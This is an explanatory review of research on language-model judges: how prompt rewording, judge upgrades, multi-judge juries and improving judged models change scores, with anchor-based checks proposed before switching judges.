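The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very inconsistent. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence score only 67.0% of the time when the prompt was identical and 61.6% of the time when it was reworded. The difference is just 5.4 points, but this judge is clearly less stable than Claude Haiku. Its verdicts change so often on identical prompts that there is less agreement for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results from judges that give the same verdict on identical prompts less than 90% of the time on a task.

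These are the average effects for the remaining judges:

| Task | Possible verdicts | Effect of rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Check a statement | Yes or no | −5.7 |
| Choose the response people preferred | A or B | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 |

Coherence was the least stable partly because it was scored on a five-point scale, which leaves more room for scores to change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the effect shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Many of the changes were also only one step on the scale. A team can therefore make a template less sensitive to wording by asking for fewer levels, though the scores will be less detailed.

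The effect of rewording also depends on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points on coherence, while Llama 3 8B lost 33.2. An earlier version of the benchmark tested three judges from one company and concluded that the task mattered more than the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that claim after results from 25 judges showed that the two matter about equally.

The researchers are also cautious about how far the results generalise. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so they grouped the judges by company before testing whether the effects exceeded 2 points, their threshold for mattering in practice. Only the effects for coherence and factual accuracy passed this test. The study has no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the wordings in each pair call for the same judgment.

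### The graded response model

A change in agreement doesn't show whether a new wording made the judge stricter or just less consistent. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a model from educational testing, where researchers need to distinguish a student's ability from the difficulty of an exam. Here the text being judged takes the student's place, and each version of the prompt acts as an exam question. The graded response model is

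P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

- Y is the score, and k is one of the possible scores.
- θ is the text's underlying quality, which stays the same for every version of the prompt.
- βₖ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher.
- α is how sharply the judge distinguishes between texts above and below that threshold.

Suppose a text has a quality of 1. With α = 2 and a threshold of 0.5 for a score of 4, it has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a new wording raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50% because the judge has become stricter. If the wording instead lowers α to 1 and leaves the threshold at 0.5, the chance falls to 62% because the judge has become worse at telling good texts from bad ones.

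Choi and colleagues applied this to seven models and made three small changes to each prompt: typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. Their stability measure starts with V, the average spread in underlying quality among texts that got the same score. They calculate V for each version of the prompt, then take

C_V = standard deviation of V / mean of V

They regard a C_V below 0.10 as acceptable. A second measure, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects real differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. It should be above 0.70.

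No model passed both tests on every criterion. Text judges mostly had a C_V below 0.30 and were most stable when judging summaries. The C_V of image judges ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, although their marginal reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96). An image judge can therefore seem dependable with one prompt and behave quite differently after a few typos.

In a test on chat replies, asking for step-by-step reasoning made Llama 4 Maverick more stable on four of five criteria but GPT-4o mini less stable on all five. Mehrabi and colleagues found the same kind of interaction.

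However, C_V does not detect a uniform shift in scores. If a new wording turned every 5 into a 4, every 4 into a 3 and so on, texts that had the same score before would still have the same score. V would not change and C_V would be zero, even though the judge had become one point stricter. The change would show up in the model's thresholds, so a team that cares about pass rates should check those as well.

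### The best judge changes with the task

In the Jury-on-Demand study, *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt template nearly constant and varied the task. Ten models judged the groundedness, relevance and completeness of summaries and of answers based on retrieved documents. The best single judge varied with the combination of task and quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at judging whether summaries were grounded in their sources, but among the weakest at judging whether they were complete.

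Even for a single quality, the best judge depended on the dataset. When judging whether document-based answers were complete, gpt-oss-20B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120B each did best on one of three datasets, though some of these leads may be due to chance because results varied considerably between runs. Answer length also mattered. Gemini 2.0 Flash checked short answers about as well as other judges, but it gave full marks to too many long ones that were ungrounded.

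Jury-on-Demand deals with this by choosing judges for each item:

1. The software compares each judge's scores with experts' scores and marks each one as close enough or not.
2. For every judge, task and quality, a small model learns to predict from features such as length, complexity and topic whether the judge will be close enough.
3. For a new item, the software picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

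Choosing a new panel of judges for each item gave a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human scores on the groundedness of document-based answers. The best single judge reached 0.63, a simple average of all 10 judges 0.58, and a panel with fixed weights learned from human labels 0.65. Most of the improvement over the simple average came from learning which judges to trust, and choosing a new panel for each item added a little more. Both methods require human labels for each task and each quality being judged, and what the system learned transferred only partially to new domains.

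Some judge models perform consistently across tasks. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small judge models on eight benchmarks. Judges from the Qwen 2.5 family exceeded 90% accuracy on mathematics but fell below 65% on general reasoning, while Phi-4 and the Qwen 3 models did about equally well on both. Even so, most judges did better on mathematics with a quick verdict and on general tasks with longer reasoning. A universal judge may therefore be possible, but a team would need to test a model on several kinds of task to identify one.

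### Prompts tuned to please one judge

People also use judges to improve the prompts of the models being judged, and those prompts can become tailored to one judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues studied this with Swiss law exam questions in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026). They used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions for four answering models over six rounds, with feedback from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a stricter one (DeepSeek-V3). They did not change the judges' own prompt. Both judges then scored the models' answers to 2,541 new questions.

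The table shows the average gain over the original instructions, in points out of 100.

| Judge used for tuning | Gain with the lenient judge | Gain with the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Strict | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Instructions tuned with the lenient judge transferred better than those tuned with the strict judge. For three of the four answering models, they scored higher than the strict judge's own instructions even when the strict judge did the scoring. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. The strict judge mostly penalised content that didn't belong in an answer, which led to narrow rules about particular statutes and types of company. The lenient judge mostly pointed out what was missing, which led to general advice on structuring a legal analysis.

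The comparison covers only two judges, so leniency may not be the real cause. The two models could differ in many other ways, such as how useful their feedback is. The higher scores also come from language models, and the researchers checked whether the answers had improved on only the ten questions with the largest gains.

The study shows that a gain measured with one judge can shrink with another, so a team that tunes a model against its judge should use a different judge for the final comparison. The study gives no reason to expect a lenient judge's template to work better on other judges, because it didn't involve tuning a judging template.

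### No direct test of a template against a universal judge

No published study appears to have compared a reused template with a universal judge on the same unseen tasks. Studies of unfamiliar formats have made different comparisons. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, for example, compared two ways of training a judge.

The closest comparison is *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), which used eight datasets with human scores on 34 criteria. The researchers gave most of their judge models three prompts: a generic request to rate quality, a prompt that named the criterion, and a full rubric that described each score. The generic prompt is similar to using a frontier model as a universal judge, and the full rubric is similar to filling in a template. They also tested Prometheus 2, the fine-tuned generalist judge, with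 the full rubric. The table shows the Pearson correlation with human scores for five of the seven models.

| Judge model | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Prometheus 2 | – | – | 0.266 |

The model mattered more than the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo with the generic prompt did better than any other model with a full rubric, and nearly all of its improvement over the generic prompt came from naming the criterion. The full rubric helped the smallest Llama model most, but Phi-3 did worse with it than with a prompt that only named the criterion.

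The rubric also helped more on some tasks than on others. Averaged over the models, it raised the correlation from 0.193 to 0.340 on one set of stories, but only from 0.421 to 0.426 on ordinary conversations. The criteria for the stories included unusual ones such as surprise. A template probably helps most when people want something that a judge wouldn't guess from the criterion's name.

These results can't settle the question for current judges. The models are more than two years old, and the datasets were public, so some of the tasks may have been in the models' training data. The rubrics also came with the datasets, whereas a team with a new task has to write its own. A proper test would use new tasks with human labels and compare three setups: a fine-tuned generalist judge, a frontier model with one general prompt, and the same model with a template filled in for each task. It would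 also need several frontier models, because a template that helps one might hurt another.

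## What changes when the judge model is replaced

A team that keeps one template for a year will probably run it on several judge models. Upgrading within one model family seems fairly safe, because the new model is closely related to the old one and often more capable. Several 2026 studies tested this by replacing the judge while keeping the items and template the same.

### Upgrades that don't raise accuracy

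Yang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, ranging from 1.7B to 32B parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges. The judges graded items from four datasets with human labels: 419 deliberately misleading pairs of answers from LLMBar, 894 pairs from PandaLM, 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena, and 200 single answers to technical questions from Judge's Verdict.

Each family has three steps from one model to the next, so testing the six steps on the three pairwise datasets gave 18 comparisons. For each comparison, the researchers counted the items only the old judge got right and those only the new judge got right, then tested whether the difference could be due to chance. After a correction for multiple tests, only two comparisons were significant, both for the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. That step raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also improved it on Chatbot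 Arena. No MiniMax release differed from its predecessor by more than 2.2 percentage points.

The table shows the full range of the Qwen3 family next to the best judge on each dataset. GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, from other companies, served as reference points.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B (%) | Qwen3 32B (%) | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3 | 67.8 | GLM-5.1 (90.0%) |
| PandaLM | 77.9 | 76.9 | MiniMax-M2.7 (85.7%) |
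| Chatbot Arena | 62.5 | 68.8 | mimo-v2-pro (74.2%) |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5 | 53.0 | GLM-5.1 (68.0%) |

No judge was best on all four datasets, and on two of them the smallest Qwen3 model did at least as well as one nearly 19 times its size. The more accurate judges were less biased. On LLMBar, swapping the order of two answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts but only 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models'.

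These results don't show that the MiniMax releases are interchangeable. With 419 pairs, a real gain of two points would be hard to detect. Two judges can also be equally accurate but disagree on many verdicts. If a new judge corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes and makes 40 new ones, accuracy stays the same and the test detects no difference, even though 80 verdicts have changed.

### Why juries add little

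A team might have several judges vote so that it depends less on any single model. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes, as with overlapping criteria in a rubric. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they are all wrong on the same items.

Yang and colleagues first formed juries by sampling one judge repeatedly. On LLMBar, the correlation between votes, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. That model is a poor test of voting, because a majority of independent judges does worse than a single judge when each is right less than half the time. But across the repeated-sample juries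 on LLMBar, a forecast that assumed independent errors was off by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for one that allowed for the correlation. Juries made up of different models also fell short of the forecast for independent voters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The main tasks were to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to choose the likelier of two explanations. There were 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and 100 people had labelled every item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

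effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

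The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as the best single judge on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on the other two (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Mixing model families didn't solve the problem. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families, and a panel with one judge from each family was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

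But a team needs human labels to find out which judge is best. In Kohli's figures for the first dataset, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average. A panel is a sensible choice for a team without labels, but its unanimous verdicts are less trustworthy than they look.

Repeating a comparison with another provider's judge has similar limits. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking of systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across judges. When two cheap judges from different providers reached the same conclusion, it matched the human one 10 percentage points more often than a single judge's conclusion did. But this gain came from filtering out one judge that agreed poorly with people. The study had only one human vote per comparison, so a case where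 both judges disagreed with the human could mean either that the judges share a bias or that the voter was unusual.

### Three ways an upgrade can change scores

Accuracy alone can't tell a team what to do about a changed judge. Zhang and Yang therefore split a judge's score into parts that can change separately:

score = g(w · z + b)

- z is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty.
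- w is the weight that each criterion gets.
- b is an offset, which makes the judge more lenient or stricter overall.
- g is a response curve, which turns the total into the reported score.

In the example below, the old judge weights soundness at 0.75 and novelty at 0.25. Each of the last three columns changes one part.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Offset rises by 1 | Weights become equal | Response curve goes flat |
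|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

A new offset shifts the scores but keeps their order, so subtracting one point corrects them. New weights change the order, and B overtakes C. The team then has to score the items again, because A and B both had a 7 under the old judge and now get a 6 and an 8, which no conversion of the old scores can reproduce. A flat response curve loses resolution. The judge may still detect that D is the weakest proposal, but its scores no longer show this, and no adjustment can recover the difference.

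Judges that weigh the same criteria differently are easy to find. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how GPT-5 and Claude used the same prompt to grade whether pairs of answers treated opposing political views even-handedly. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never addressed the request. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade, apparently because it put more weight on whether the two answers were comparable in substance.

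The formula simplifies by assuming that the old and new judges assess each criterion identically and differ only in how they use the assessments. Zhang and Yang can't observe the weights, so they infer the type of change from patterns in the scores.

### Three upgrades with one template

Zhang and Yang studied three upgrades of open models: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 (both 27B), Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 (both 24B). They downloaded fixed versions of the models, so no provider could alter them during the study, and registered their prompts and analysis before each stage of data collection.

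The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the soundness of the submissions and identified their flaws. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, a fixed set that every judge scores so that the results can be compared. Twelve anchors were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary submissions. The other 300 proposals formed a pool for checking whether the anchors were representative.

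The table gives changes in average score in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. Separation is the gap between the average scores of the sound and flawed anchors, also in SD. The last three rows are for the pool.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change on anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
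| Change on the pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Kendall's tau, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs with the new judge | 18% | 26% | 86% |

The newer versions of Qwen and Mistral were more lenient judges than the older ones. Gemma's change on the pool was small enough to be due to chance.

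Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's change as mainly a shifted offset. The two versions differed by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool, and Qwen 3.6 was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals alike.

Gemma's average score changed little between versions because larger changes in opposite directions partly offset each other. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they rated highest. A judge that ranked proposals in the same order but used more of the scale could produce this pattern. The rankings are better evidence that the order changed, because the two versions had a tau of only 0.51 with each other, while each had a tau of 0.70 or higher with a second run of itself. The new order may well be an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' soundness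 ratings, and none of the other five judges exceeded 0.35. A new judge can therefore be better than the old one even when the two judges' scores can't be compared.

A team that funds the top 30% of proposals would see some of this turnover even without an upgrade, because a judge's scores vary from run to run. When Qwen 3.5 scored the pool twice, 24% of its top 30% changed, and the figure for Qwen 3.6 was 29%. The upgrade therefore accounts for only about 12 points of Qwen's turnover. Picking proposals at random would replace 70% of the list.

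Mistral's 59% is harder to interpret because Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its top 30% depends mostly on how the software breaks ties. In a separate analysis of the 220 proposals that all six judges had scored, turnover for the three upgrades was 34% to 52%.

Switching to a judge from another model family was usually worse. On those 220 proposals, 12 such switches replaced 40% to 77% of the proposals in the top 30% and shifted the average score by up to 1.6 standard deviations.

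### How one template stopped working

Mistral 3.2 could still find problems in the proposals, but it failed to convert its assessments into distinct scores. This was not a software fault, since all its replies were readable and it wrote a different justification for each proposal before giving nearly all of them the same score. When asked only to list defects, it found an average of 8.75 in the flawed anchors and 8.0 in the sound ones, whereas Mistral 3.1 had listed slightly more defects in the sound ones. A team that checked only the average score would have concluded that the new judge was more lenient and subtracted a constant, which would still have left nearly all the proposals with the same score.

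Zhang and Yang then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and ran both versions again on the 48 anchors.

| Judge and prompt | Spread of scores (SD, in points) | Share with the most common score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1, original | 0.94 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Mistral 3.1, reworded | 0.87 | 60% | 1.17 |
| Mistral 3.2, original | 0.31 | 90% | 0.24 |
| Mistral 3.2, reworded | 0.53 | 65% | 0.92 |

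Rewording the prompt restored part of the new judge's spread and raised its separation above the old judge's separation with the original prompt. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, had little effect on the spread when the original prompt was used.

This is the most direct evidence against assuming that a template keeps its meaning when only the judge model changes. A team could have tested both wordings on Mistral 3.1, found that the spread of scores hardly differed, and picked the one that failed after the upgrade. The result comes from one paraphrase and one upgrade, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it means that a test of a template's sensitivity to wording applies only to the judge used in the test.

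The same upgrade also had different effects on another task. All six judges reviewed 48 short pieces of Python code, half of them with a deliberately inserted bug. Mistral 3.2 was again more lenient than its predecessor, by 0.79 SD, but its scores didn't collapse onto one value. The most common score made up only 31% of the total, and separation fell only slightly, from 1.66 to 1.50. Qwen's clear shift towards leniency on proposals almost disappeared on code. Gemma's separation improved on code, as it had on proposals.

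The code task needed its own rubric, so the difference between tasks could partly come from the wording, which had mattered a lot for Mistral 3.2 on proposals. Either way, a team that uses one template for several tasks has to check a new judge on each task.

Edits to the judge's prompt can have equally large effects. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (ICLR 2026) reports that the same outputs averaged 0.0 out of 10 under version 0 of a judge, 8.0 under version 1 and 10.0 under version 2. These seem to be versions of the judge's prompt, with ChatGPT as the judge throughout. The comparison covered only eight outputs, and version 0 rejected all of them for breaking the required format, so it shows how large the effect can be but doesn't estimate its usual size.

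### Why supplying the same facts did not close the gap

The old and new judges might disagree because one has more information. For example, a newer model may have been trained on the published version of a proposal. Qwen 3.6 correctly recognised 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. If a difference in information explains the disagreement, giving both judges the same information should remove it.

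Zhang and Yang had another model extract about six neutral facts from each proposal, such as its method and datasets, and added them to the prompt. As a control, they tried irrelevant facts, which were true of the research area but said nothing specific about the proposal. The table shows the absolute difference between old and new scores.

| | No extra facts | Real facts | Irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
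| Qwen (80 proposals) | 0.32 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Gemma (48 proposals) | 0.26 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.15 SD |

Real facts narrowed the gap only slightly, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. The most likely explanation is that the judges were reacting to the extra block of text and not to its content, though this effect was statistically clear only for Qwen. A team that adds a background section to its template may therefore change its scores even if the section contains no useful information.

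The researchers also tried giving the judges a list of defects based on the human reviews. The list seemed to help Qwen but had little effect on Gemma, and they found no benefit in a preregistered follow-up with Mistral.

The experiment is limited because the neutral facts covered only about 5% of the problems that reviewers had identified, and the lists of defects covered 29%. Better evidence from experts might bring the judges closer together. However, the results rule out the simpler fix of having a model summarise each item for both judges.

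Another language model compared the old and new judges' written explanations for each proposal. Where the score had changed by at least a point, the explanations had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. With Gemma and Mistral especially, the new judges seem to have interpreted the proposals differently as well as scoring them differently, which breaks the formula's assumption that z stays the same. No person checked the comparisons, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

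### Upgrades of hosted essay graders

Most teams use models that run on a provider's servers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested five upgrades of such models on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored every essay three times with the same rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The last column uses a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

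| Upgrade | Change in average score | Pearson correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

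All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and their direction was unpredictable even within one family, since Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, scores would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. The school would not detect the drop by checking the correlation with human scores, because that correlation rose slightly.

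Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five upgrades, although Sunkavalli had expected it to miss these shifts too. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the shifts, but detecting the 19-point change in Opus would have taken about 100 essays.

The human scores are a rough standard because they came from websites where students submit practice essays, and there is no record of who graded them. All the models ran on one Amazon service, and the way that service runs them could explain some of the changes in scores. A school would see different scores whatever the cause, so neither limit matters much to it.

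### What can survive a change of judge

Two judges can agree closely when the categories are clear. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to sort model outputs into five categories according to whether they contained explicit reasoning. The two judges chose the same category for 96.9% of 572,645 outputs. Nearly a third of the outputs had no text to classify, but without them agreement was still 95.5%.

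Vaguer categories transfer less well. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) used LLM judges to label whether academic peer reviews read more like quick impressions or careful analysis. Given the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.6 distributed their labels quite differently. For example, Sonnet 3.7 was more likely to label a short review as containing no evaluation.

Good criteria can also remain useful when the judge is replaced. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) developed a set of criteria with one judge, gpt-oss-120B, then tested the same set unchanged with four other judges. All five judges were more accurate on RubricBench with these criteria than without any, and their average accuracy rose from 57.4% to 80.6%. This is strong support for reusing criteria, since even criteria that people wrote separately for each question had brought most judges only to about 85%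 on that benchmark.

The size of the benefit can vary widely, though. *EvoLM* (2026) used a small Qwen3 judge to train a model to write rubrics, then tested the rubrics with other judges. Compared with rubrics from an untrained model, they raised accuracy on one benchmark by 22.7 points for a larger Qwen3 judge but by only 3.4 points for OLMo 3 7B.

Both tests measured how often a judge preferred the best answer to a question, so they couldn't detect leniency that applied equally to all the answers. Absolute scores are more sensitive to a change of judge. When *Omni-Persona* (2026) replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6-sol under the same prompt, the main ranking of models held up reasonably well, but the scores changed more. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that its graders change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare new scores with those in earlier system cards, the safety reports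 that accompany its models.

Rankings are safer only when the models being ranked are far enough apart. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ranked models with four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The rank correlation (tau) between pairs of judges was 0.87 to 0.96 on the AlpacaEval benchmark but only 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard.

The evidence on customer support is weaker. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored the same retail and telecom calls with one rubric, and neither was closer to the human scores on every measure. In one retail setting, GPT-4.1's score for whether the agent's requests for confirmation were necessary was about twice the human score, while GPT-5's was about half. The researchers compared average scores, so errors on individual calls could cancel out. They also work for Sprinklr, which sells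 customer-service software.

### A test to run before switching

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before using it to score anything important. The test takes about 200 calls and covers three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Have the scores lost resolution? | More than half of the anchors get the same score, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
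| Has the order changed? | The tau between old and new rankings is lower than either judge's tau with a repeat of itself | Score everything again with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Have the scores only shifted? | The judges disagree on whether more than 10% of the anchors pass | Calibrate, by using the anchors to convert old scores to the new scale |

Answering the first question requires checking both warning signs. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the anchors, Mistral 3.2's separation fell below 0.30 only about half the time, but its share of identical scores was far above the limit. The anchors also have to include known good and bad items, because a small random sample may have too few of either to measure separation. About 24 well-chosen anchors were enough for judges that worked normally.

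Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention and wrote them into a formal rule only after much of the data existed, so the rule's success on Qwen, Gemma and Mistral is a demonstration rather than an independent test. Moderate changes to the thresholds made little difference to those results, but three upgrades can't show that the thresholds suit other judges.

The first independent trial of the rule was the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, with the thresholds already fixed. Each model scored the 48 anchors three times, for 288 calls in total. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter, averaging 5.25 compared with 5.96 for GPT-5.4. Separation remained high, at 3.11. For 12.5% of the anchors, the judges disagreed on whether the anchor reached the pass mark of 6. Under the rule, these results called for calibration.

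The researchers then had both models score 220 more proposals. The shift was larger on these, at 0.73 SD, and the judges gave different pass/fail verdicts on 32.7% of them. Scoring the anchors had revealed the problem but made it look much smaller, perhaps because a set chosen to include clearly sound and clearly flawed work has fewer borderline cases. Calibration reduced the disagreement to 19.1%.

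This trial skipped the question about order. On the anchors, the two models' rankings had a tau of 0.85, lower than GPT-5.4's tau with itself (0.89) or GPT-5.5's (0.92). By the published test, the team should have rescored the proposals or kept GPT-5.4 instead of calibrating. The Qwen, Gemma and Mistral upgrades also fail this question, so no upgrade with the necessary measurements passes it, even the Qwen one, which the researchers treat as mainly a shift. The test would therefore almost never recommend calibration. A more useful version would rule out calibration only when tau drops by at least a set amount, based on how much reordering the team can tolerate.

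A second trial replaced DeepSeek's V4 Flash with its larger V4 Pro and also ended in a recommendation to calibrate. The new judge was 0.42 SD more lenient and separated good from bad slightly better. Nobody checked that result on a larger pool.

Whether calibration helps also depends on how the team uses the scores. A team with a pass mark can benefit, as the GPT trial showed, although a conversion fitted to the anchors predicted Gemma 4's scores less accurately than Gemma 3's unchanged scores did. A team that picks the top 30% gains nothing, because a conversion that preserves the order of the scores selects the same proposals. The team can only find out whether the new judge would rank the proposals differently by having it score them again.

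## What changes when the models being judged improve

Even if a team keeps the same judge, that judge will have to grade answers from newer models. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so a judge that caught most of the old model's errors may miss the new model's.

### Judges trained on older answers

Singh and colleagues treat new questions and new responses as separate kinds of change. To test how fine-tuned judges are affected when the models they judge improve, they sorted nine open models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older models solved 17% to 26% of problems on a single attempt and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model so that a judge couldn't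 pick the right answer by recognising a model's style. The older and newer pairs covered the same questions.

They then trained three models as judges with three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a judge to reproduce correct judgments that GPT-4o wrote. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to favour a correct judgment over an incorrect one. The third recipe combines the two. As on JudgeBench, the judge had to pick the right answer in both presentation orders, so guessing would score 25%.

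If A(old, new) is the accuracy of a judge trained on older answers and tested on newer ones, the main measures are

future-proofing = A(old, new) − A(old, old)

refresh advantage = A(new, new) − A(old, new)

backward compatibility = A(new, old) − A(old, old)

The table gives each in percentage points, for questions absent from training.

| Judge model | Recipe | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
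|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 24B | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

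Judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones. With 2,500 pairs in each test, a drop of less than about three points could be chance for any one judge, but all nine judges dropped. Retraining on newer answers helped every judge, by 4.1 points on average, and lowered accuracy on older answers by only 1.1 points. A team that can train only one judge should therefore use the newer answers. The paper also suggests that larger judges gain more from retraining, but it mistakenly attributes Ministral 8B's 7.6-point gain to Mistral 24B. With DPO, the two gained almost the same amount.

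New questions were a bigger problem for the judges than new answers. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in training than on questions that had, with an average drop of 4.9 points and a maximum of 10.2. All of these questions came from the same dataset, so accuracy could fall further on a different task.

The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The researchers trained two of the three models in this test. The six judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer answers and gained 1.3 to 4.4 points from retraining. How quickly a judge goes out of date therefore seems to depend on the subject.

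A cheaper option is to give the old judge some extra training on newer answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on the mathematics problems. These are the accuracies on newer answers:

| Judge model | Old judge (%) | Old judge with extra training (%) | Retrained from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
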